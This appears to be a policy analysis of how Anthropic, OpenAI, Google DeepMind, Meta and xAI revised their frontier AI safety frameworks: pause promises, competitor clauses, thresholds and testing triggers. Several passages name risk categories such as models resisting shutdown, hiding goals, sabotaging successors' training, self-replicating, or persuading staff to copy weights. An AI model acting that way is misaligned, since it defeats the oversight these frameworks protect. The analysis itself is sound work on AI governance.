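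The argument from competition is also weaker for a company in the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if others were going ahead, Anthropic would not be "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem" by continuing. This is plausible for a developer well behind the leaders, but the leader may introduce a dangerous capability months before anyone else and may push its rivals to hurry. In April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

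No company has tried a pause under these conditions, so it is hard to know how others would react. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have prompted joint action. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which is some evidence that competitors respond to what it does. But publishing a framework demands much less of a company than stopping work, so their willingness to publish is little evidence that they would also pause.

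### Safeguards that one company cannot build

Anthropic's argument also rests on the difficulty of the required safeguards. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could meet the ASL-3 standard alone and at a reasonable cost, but might be unable to meet higher standards without help. It cites RAND, a research organisation that ranks protections against the theft of model weights. The highest level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

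RAND's remark is about SL5, but the protection that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry was roughly SL4, one level lower. Williams and Freund describe it as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. SL4 may also be out of reach for one company, or so expensive that paying for it would mean falling behind, but RAND's remark doesn't establish either.

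Even if SL4 were impossible, that alone would not be a reason to drop the pause. A pause commitment exists for cases where a safeguard is not ready, and a safeguard nobody can build is the extreme case. Impossibility matters because it would make the pause very long, and Anthropic is much more likely to lose its place among the leading developers in a long pause than in a short one. The argument about security therefore depends on the argument about competition. Someone who thinks the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped will see an impossible safeguard as a reason to stop.

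Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by this stage, and expected clear evidence of dangerous abilities to persuade them. Instead, its test results fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic also writes that politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

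Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, similarly wrote that the situation might be different if there were "strong and broad political will" to treat AI like nuclear power, and that overreaching can do harm. Williams and Freund reply that a company which sees regulation as the solution should push harder for it than Anthropic has. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes goes further, arguing that political will depends partly on what leading developers tell the public, so chief executives who call a pause undesirable help create the political climate they then cite as a reason not to pause.

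### Reports and goals in place of the pause

When Anthropic removed the pause commitment, it also added Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. It argues that ambitious but achievable goals will do more good than promises it cannot keep.

The reports have advantages over the old text. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can do harm before any customer sees them. Anthropic must also state whether it thinks it has reached the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry, and whether its safeguards meet them. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this as a reason not to declare it. Anthropic is more likely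 to admit to a danger if doing so doesn't require it to stop work.

The drawback is that the admission may then have no effect. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that found the risk unacceptable but justified going ahead anyway would cause the same reaction as a broken promise to pause. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, liked the emphasis on open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

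Anthropic's own experience is the best evidence about what motivates it, and that evidence favours the old approach. Anthropic describes its policy as a "forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching new models, and says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with the ASL-3 standard. The success it cites therefore came from a requirement that could block a launch. The roadmap's goals are still public, but missing them does not block a launch. Mowshowitz doubts that the embarrassment of missing a public goal will push the company as hard, and Anthropic offers little evidence that it will.

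Outsiders also have limited means of checking the new documents. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an external review only if a report covered highly capable models and left out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic said at the time that none of its models required one yet. Version 3.2 also requires a review, which may be private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who had regular clearance.

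Williams and Freund suggest unilateral commitments that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. These suggestions weaken their defence of version 3.0. They compare keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and invoking the exception, and dropping it openly, and they prefer the last. But Anthropic could also have kept a duty to pause as the default and lifted it only with clear evidence that a careless rival was about to catch up. That would have addressed the worry about competition while keeping the duty to pause in place when the evidence was unclear.

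### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that others relied on and making later promises by AI companies harder to believe. He does not think the company should have kept an unworkable policy for the sake of consistency, and he thanks it for announcing the change before having to act on it.

Much of his evidence concerns what employees said. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause sentence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more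 ironclad view" of the commitments than he now thinks made sense. He includes himself among those who acted poorly.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always reserved the right to amend the policy, that the text included the exception for careless rivals, and that the company never refused a pause that a model had triggered. Kaplan denied that the change was "any kind of U-turn". Mowshowitz reports Karnofsky's defence that the mistake was to make specific commitments at all, because a company knows too little in advance to choose them well. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and both Thomas and Habryka say that he had long described them as less than binding. Karnofsky also sees the angry reaction to version 3.0 as a sign of the trouble that hard commitments cause. Mowshowitz replies that only such anger enforced the commitments.

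Both sides are partly right. Anthropic did not violate a commitment in force, because it changed the rule first. But a pause commitment is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected pausing to become hard. Karnofsky himself called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in version 3.0, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's description.

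The dates make the charge somewhat stronger. According to Thomas, many employees could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that March and May, both with the general promise at the top. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the text, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the new version only "very recently". But for about a year, the published policy contained a firm promise that people inside the company were debating whether to replace.

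### Meta's rule for high-risk models

Meta's 2025 framework listed "Do not release" as the consequence for a model that reached the high-risk threshold. If tests indicated that a model would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophic outcome, Meta promised not to release it outside the company and to work on reducing the risk to a moderate level. The text Zhu quotes for this level does not require Meta to stop training.

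In April 2026 Meta changed the consequence to "Deploy with mitigations". It may now release such a model if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower and it has strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. Meta reported this change plainly in its changelog.

How much of its commitment Meta gave up depends on how one reads the old rule. If a high test result ruled out release for good, the new version is clearly looser, because safeguards can now make the model releasable. But the old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and there would be less reason to do that if the model could never be released. The more natural reading is that Meta could always release a model once its safeguards worked. In that case, the new text mainly makes this explicit and sets a higher standard of proof. Zhu codes the change as mixed and so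 counts it as a weakening.

The revision gives little evidence that Meta loosened its commitments overall. Among existing commitments that changed materially, Zhu found that 11 loosened and 13 tightened. Meta had also changed the trigger for withholding release in its unlabelled revision of March 2025, from help towards "a catastrophic outcome" to help towards "a threat scenario". Zhu considers this change material, though its effect depends on which scenarios Meta lists.

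Meta also has a critical level above high, and a promise to stop development at that level would be closer to Anthropic's old commitment. Zhu prints only a selection of Meta's changes in full, and none of them concerns the critical level, so the rule there could still have changed. The evidence that Meta loosened its pledge therefore concerns release, and it is much weaker than the evidence against Anthropic.

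### One model under the old and new texts

In a hypothetical case, a company is partway through training a model when testers find that it gives people with basic technical training significant help in making a known biological weapon. The filters that should block such requests fail when testers attack them, and the company has not finished securing the model's weights. A rival with weaker safeguards will have a similar model in a few months.

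Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to pause scaling, delay the release, or both, until it can meet the ASL-3 requirements. A careless but otherwise ordinary rival a few months behind doesn't change this, because that falls far short of the extreme emergency in which the policy allows an exception.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reaches a capability threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic has to stop training until it has secured the weights to that standard. It can release the model with interim safeguards only if they are as protective as the full ones, which rules out filters that fail under attack. But Anthropic may lower its requirements if a competitor is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards and this poses a serious risk to the world.

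Under version 3.4, Anthropic has no stated duty to stop training. The model is dangerous but not highly capable, so the delay duties do not apply, whether or not the rival exists. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such models, and releasing this one with broken filters would violate that promise. But the policy does not specify a pause for such a violation, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause.

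The rival affects Anthropic's obligations if further training makes the model able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and therefore highly capable. Anthropic would then have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, but it has no such evidence because the rival is a few months behind. It would also have to match its competitors' precautions if all of them could make a strong argument for safety, but this rival cannot. Since neither duty applies, Anthropic may continue.

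Suppose instead that Meta had built the original model and rated it high-risk. Under both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its framework, Meta could keep training but could not release the model while the filters failed. The versions can differ only once the filters work. If Meta rebuilds the filters and has strong evidence that attackers cannot get past them, the 2026 text allows release. The 2025 text allows it only if "Do not release" referred to the model as first tested, and not to the same model with working safeguards.

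## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards or pauses depend on what rival developers do. For example, Anthropic's duty to delay a highly capable model applies only while the company has a "significant lead", so it lapses when a rival catches up.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competitor clauses work differently. An adjustment clause permits a developer to lower its safeguards after a rival has released a comparable model without them. The developer changes its requirements, and outsiders may be able to see the change. A relative-risk provision lets a developer judge its model by the danger it adds to what rivals have already released. The requirement stays the same, but a model can meet it more easily because other companies' models have already raised the level of danger.

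### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to stop developing a model whose risk was still rated critical after safeguards. The rule did not refer to other companies.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium grades and redefined High and Critical as levels of capability. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new kind of route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It no longer has to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model and get a grade of medium, a method it now calls flawed.

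If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After that, the model needs enough protection during development to minimise the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

This is stricter than the beta in one respect. In 2023, OpenAI could keep developing a model with critical capabilities if safeguards brought its second grade down to high. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until a Critical standard exists. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides what would end the halt. It had not written the standard by April 2025, when it had no model at Critical and expected to revise the framework before it built one. The commentary *OpenAI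 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

The adjustment clause is in section 4.3 of version 2. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

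- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the trigger as a rival's release of a high-risk system, but under the framework itself, a rival only has to develop one. The difference matters because the public cannot use an unreleased model. If a rival keeps a dangerous model private, OpenAI's safeguards still prevent about as much misuse as before.

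Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out the announcement's statement that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". The conditions make the clause much narrower than that statement suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although outsiders could check the information OpenAI must share.

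It is unclear whether OpenAI could also use the clause to lift its halt on work at the Critical level. A rival's Critical system is one of the triggers, and OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, so OpenAI could arguably resume work on a Critical model because a competitor had built one carelessly. The condition on overall risk counts against this reading, since a second poorly protected Critical model would probably add to the danger.

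OpenAI also has a relative-risk provision, in section 4.2, which may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. None of the four conditions applies here, so OpenAI could conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because a rival's are poor, without announcing an adjustment or keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

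### Google DeepMind's promise to put a model on hold

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. Under version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, if the tests flagged a model before the matching safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take additional steps such as running more precise tests. Those steps had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that no model at such a level was deployed without appropriate safeguards. The company had therefore promised either to stop or to achieve the same result in another way.

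In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) weakened this by removing the guarantee about the result. If available safeguards might not be sufficient, the company's response plan "may involve" a hold.

Version 2.0 also added a clause that, read literally, made the whole framework conditional on what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI two months later, Google DeepMind did not promise to confirm what rivals had done, announce a change or remain more careful than they were.

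Google DeepMind removed both provisions in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September. Removing the sentence about a hold loosened the framework, but removing the general condition about rivals tightened it. Under version 3.0, the company still cannot externally deploy a model that has reached a critical level for misuse until an internal body has found its safety case adequate. Version 2.0 required this approval only for general availability, so the newer version is stricter about releases.

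Google DeepMind's promise about development is much weaker than its rule on release. It can continue training such a model without safeguards against misuse. Its criteria for further development include adequate security for the model's weights, but version 3.0 does not specify a halt if that security is inadequate. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Google DeepMind's commitments as voided, which fits what happened to the promise about development but not the rule on release.

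### Relative risk in Google DeepMind's current framework

Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind consider other companies' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. The company reasons that if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. A rival's careless release can therefore make approval easier, though Google DeepMind also weighs how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It does not have to disclose that the comparison affected a decision.

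Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it may accept a lower one if this matches or exceeds the security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risks. Adequate security is the only criterion that still applies to further development, so another developer's poor security could make it easier for Google DeepMind to keep training.

The company also changed the comparison that could justify lower security. In version 2.0, it might adjust its recommendations if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the comparison is with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". A rival's weak security can therefore be a reason to lower security, whether or not the rival's model has done any harm.

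Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, is the latest of the four versions that Zhu collected. It keeps both comparisons almost word for word and extends the one for releases to a new, lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In version 3.0 a model was acceptable "if, for example" it met the listed criteria. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the criteria now read as requirements. The company also raised its recommended security for models at the critical misuse levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, considers it an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

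### How small additions accumulate

Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk relative to competitors could together weaken standards over time. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any company breaking its own rules.

Suppose there is a 1.0% chance each year that someone will use a public AI model to cause a catastrophe. Three developers, A, B and C, take turns releasing models. Each accepts a release if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the models already available.

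| Release | Developer | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added to the latest level | Added to the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 | B | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | C | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | A | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 6 | C | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

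Every release passes the test, yet after six releases the risk has more than doubled, and after twelve it would be 3.4%. If the developers measured against the original 1.0% instead, B's first release would fail, because the total risk would be 0.4 points above that level. The risk rises because each company takes the others' latest releases as its starting point, not because anyone cuts a safeguard to get ahead, as developers do in models of racing.

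The example assumes that each new model adds some danger. A model no more dangerous than those already available might add none, which would leave the total unchanged. But developers usually release a new model because it can do more than the old ones.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a fixed baseline for part of their assessment. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds measure it against a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore doesn't change whether a model counts as dangerous under these thresholds. It can change how much protection the company thinks the model needs, because the baseline for that judgment changes as competitors release models.

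A fixed limit on total risk would stop the rise, but developers have barely begun to set one. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, because the frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a number, the level of risk that counts as "acceptable" can rise with the baseline.

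OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far companies can weaken their safeguards by taking turns. Suppose three developers block 99%, 98% and 97% of dangerous requests, and all of them have OpenAI's clause. The company at 97% can't use the clause to go lower, because neither rival is weaker. The other two can fall only to just above 97%. If a fourth company without such a clause then releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%, this condition would let all three fall to just above 60%. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk should prevent most of that fall, but only if OpenAI counts the harm its own safeguards were still preventing.

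### When a safeguard no longer prevents much harm

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little once someone releases an equally capable model without one. OpenAI makes this argument in section 4.3, writing that a rival's unguarded system could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk.

Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with a weapon and its filters stop 95 of them. If no other model will help, the filters have kept 95 people from getting assistance. If an equally capable model without filters is available and 90 of the 95 switch to it, the filters have stopped only five. They still cost the same to run and still wrongly refuse questions from legitimate biologists. A developer might then do more good by spending the money on defences against biological attack.

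This argument is sound in some cases, but it depends on the rival's model being a real substitute. In the three-developer example, each new model was slightly more dangerous than the ones before it, so the older models could not fully replace it. The developer that wants to release its model also judges how similar the models are.

It also matters whether the unguarded model will stay available. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, but a rival that runs its model on its own servers can repair the filters within weeks. A company that had lowered its safeguards in the meantime would then have weaker safeguards than the rival. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify when an adjustment ends, although the duty to remain more protective than the rival implies that OpenAI would have to restore its safeguards.

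The argument also doesn't carry over well from misuse to loss of control. A criminal who can't use one model may switch to another, but a model that escapes its developer's control does damage even if a rival's model has already escaped. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company lists other firms' models as a consideration when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not safeguards for models that could speed up or automate AI research. It does allow the comparison when it judges security in both cases. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers all of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement.

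The argument therefore supports a clause that applies only to misuse, and only when an equally dangerous model is public and likely to remain so. OpenAI's clause is broader because it also covers models that a rival has developed but not released.

### Other developers and the use of these clauses

Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve developers measure risk relative to competitors, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This wording makes it hard to predict when a company would stop.

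Promises to halt are still common on paper. METR's December 2025 counts imply that, of the eight developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, at least five had conditions for halting deployment and at least four had conditions for halting development. So the retreats at the four best-known companies did not mean that halting clauses had disappeared across the industry.

The eight include xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but these totals do not show whether any of the three has a halting clause or a competitor clause. Zhu found no second labelled version of Amazon's framework, so there is no sign that Amazon has dropped a promise to halt, if it made one. Microsoft and xAI have both revised their frameworks. xAI published no account of its changes, so the only way to tell whether it removed such a promise is to compare the versions.

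No developer is known to have invoked an adjustment clause. OpenAI's conditions require it to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so if it follows them, an invocation should be easier to detect than most changes in a company's safeguards. Under relative-risk provisions, however, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have given weight to a rival's weak safeguards in any release decision since 2025 without having to announce it.

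## Capability thresholds that became fewer or less exact

A promise to add safeguards or stop work depends on the capability threshold that triggers it. If a company raises the threshold, or makes it so vague that nobody can tell when a model has reached it, the promise binds less even though its own wording is the same. "Simplifying" a set of thresholds can mean four different things:

- **Fewer levels.** This loosens a framework only if the dropped level carried a duty, such as extra safeguards or a report.
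- **Fewer risk areas.** This usually loosens it, because a test result in a dropped area no longer triggers anything.
- **Loss of a number.** Outsiders then find it harder to check whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the ability it describes may be greater, smaller or the same.
- **Loss of the rule on when to test.** This loosens the framework if the company may now test later or less often, since it cannot act on a threshold that it hasn't noticed a model crossing.

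### Fewer levels

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium grades in version 2 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That description fits medium poorly, since medium was the highest grade at which the beta allowed a release. Dropping the label still removed no duty, because OpenAI could have stated the same rule as a promise to release only models graded below high. But the change did leave outsiders with less information. When OpenAI graded o1-preview medium, they learned that the model was above low, and version 2 has no grade for a model partway to High.

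OpenAI's changes to the definitions of High and Critical matter more. In biology and chemistry, the 2023 beta rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw weak new threats as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Version 2 covers new threats only at Critical, and only if they are "highly dangerous", so a model that helps an expert make a weak new pathogen may now be below both thresholds. OpenAI also narrowed Critical. A model that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat was Critical under the beta but is only High under version 2.

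OpenAI made its Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. The beta required a model to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires this only in many well-defended critical systems. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects that it depends on automation, since a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could replace them.

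Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two AI Safety Levels (ASLs) beyond its models' current capabilities, while version 3.0 specifies them only for the next level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to plan further ahead. Version 3.0 still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections that Anthropic promises to maintain, but it drops the ASL-4 standards. Anthropic had never clearly defined those standards, so the main loss was the stronger security standard.

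Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research are a clearer example of loosening. The old policy had a lower threshold for a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher one, still measured as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Under the old policy, if a model could replace a junior researcher but sped up progress by only a third, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, that model is below the threshold, so Anthropic doesn't have to make such a case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

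In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside the critical ones in version 3.1 of its framework. The lower misuse threshold belongs to this new tier.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

OpenAI's beta tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Version 2 tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion altogether. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, to a new class of "research categories". OpenAI promises to study the danger and develop tests in these areas, but it has set no High or Critical threshold for them.

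OpenAI's beta framework rated persuasion risk high if a model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI now includes a risk area only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It says persuasion does not meet these criteria, referring to its definition of severe harm. But the beta included persuasion while defining catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms.

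Fortune reported that OpenAI would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. But the terms of service bind customers, whereas the beta framework required OpenAI itself to hold back a model with a high persuasion score until safeguards had reduced the risk. Version 2 doesn't require this at any persuasion score, so the framework is narrower in scope and therefore looser.

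OpenAI's strongest argument is that many problems of persuasion need a society-wide response, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this for ordinary persuasion but not for the beta's critical level, which he thinks no such response could handle. He is right to separate the two, because the beta's sample tests for persuasion included whether a model could get employees to copy its weights or run code with a hidden flaw, and labels on political advertising wouldn't help there. OpenAI kept some of this work in its research categories, which cover deception aimed at safeguards and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) by models that act alone.

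The change on self-copying is less well known but may be as important. Under the beta, a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction was rated critical, so OpenAI could not develop it further without safeguards that lowered the rating. Under Version 2, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to define a threshold after finding the ability it was meant to catch.

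OpenAI's reasons are better for nuclear threats. It argues that a weapon requires scarce material and classified expertise, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and promises to raise safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model proves capable. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, only a capability under "active assessment". Zhu found that Anthropic also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, and did not announce the change.

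In the same revision, Anthropic added high-stakes sabotage, the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or used. A week later it added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its separate compliance framework. These may have little effect because, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the framework's tiers carry no binding safeguards. Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' policies.

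In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings (quoted in iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). The threshold extends the framework's scope, but it has no number, so it is unclear when a model would cross it.

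Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to models that might resist human control or shutdown, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. This expanded an existing area. According to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the earlier text already covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' goals.

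Meta's 2026 revision may be another expansion, since it added many commitments. But Zhu's paper gives only the number of commitments added, so it does not show that Meta added loss of control as a risk area with its own threshold.

### Numbers that disappeared

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

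Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" is the most visible change and probably the least important, because the number was only an example and "substantially" may well mean less than double. Under Zhu's rulebook, deleting an example is not a material change, but in his note on this case he gives the lost number as his reason for calling it a weakening. His verdict is still defensible, because Google DeepMind made two other changes to the same sentence.

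One change replaced a fixed baseline with one that can move. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024 and 50% faster in 2025 and 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI doing the research. A new model then raises it to twice the original pace. Progress has doubled compared with 2020–2024, but it has risen by a third compared with the previous two years and by 75% compared with the whole period since 2020. "Historical rates" could mean any of these baselines, and the company chooses which one to use.

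The other change was to delete "can". Under the old text, a model reached the threshold once it was able to speed up research that much. Under the new text, it reaches the threshold only once someone has used it and progress has accelerated. A company can test for an ability before it relies on a model, but it learns about an acceleration only afterwards. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The deletion did sharpen this definition, since past use is easier to establish than potential use, but a model now reaches the threshold later.

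OpenAI and Anthropic made their thresholds for automated AI research more exact. The critical level in OpenAI's beta framework covered a model that could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed for training. Under version 2, a model is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic's version 3.0 also measured progress against fixed years, but version 3.4 dropped them in July 2026. An exact threshold can still be lax. For example, a model that did all of OpenAI's research at the level of a good human scientist, and tripled the pace, would fit the beta's description of critical but might meet neither of OpenAI's new tests.

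xAI removed a number that applied directly to releases. Zhu quotes its December 2025 framework, in which the criterion for deployment was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie and measures how often it does. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In the version of 30 June 2026 it instead promises to apply "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk, incorporating a margin of security", to decide whether the risk is acceptable. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act, so xAI may have been adapting the text for European regulators, but it published no explanation.

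### When a company has to test

Three developers each replaced a rule that required tests after a model's power increased by a set amount. OpenAI and Anthropic measured that increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Developer | Old trigger | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Effective compute more than doubles, or there is a major breakthrough in algorithms | A new or updated deployment might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
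| Anthropic, February 2026 | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Naver, July 2026 | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards |

OpenAI's beta framework called for tests during training as well as before release, with a round at each doubling of effective compute. A training run that ended with eight times the effective compute of the last tested model would have needed about three rounds. Under version 2, OpenAI could meet the general rule with one round before release. It tests at a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. Testing during development matters for the Critical level because that level is supposed to trigger safeguards before development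 is complete. OpenAI does not mention the removal of the compute trigger in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

The new rule is broader in other respects. It covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and changes such as releasing a model's weights. But a footnote exempts most models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained from a larger model's outputs) if the original was below High. These models ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The exemption makes sense for compressed copies, which are seldom more capable than the original, but less sense for fine-tuned models, which can gain abilities. Zhu counts the exemption as an undisclosed weakening.

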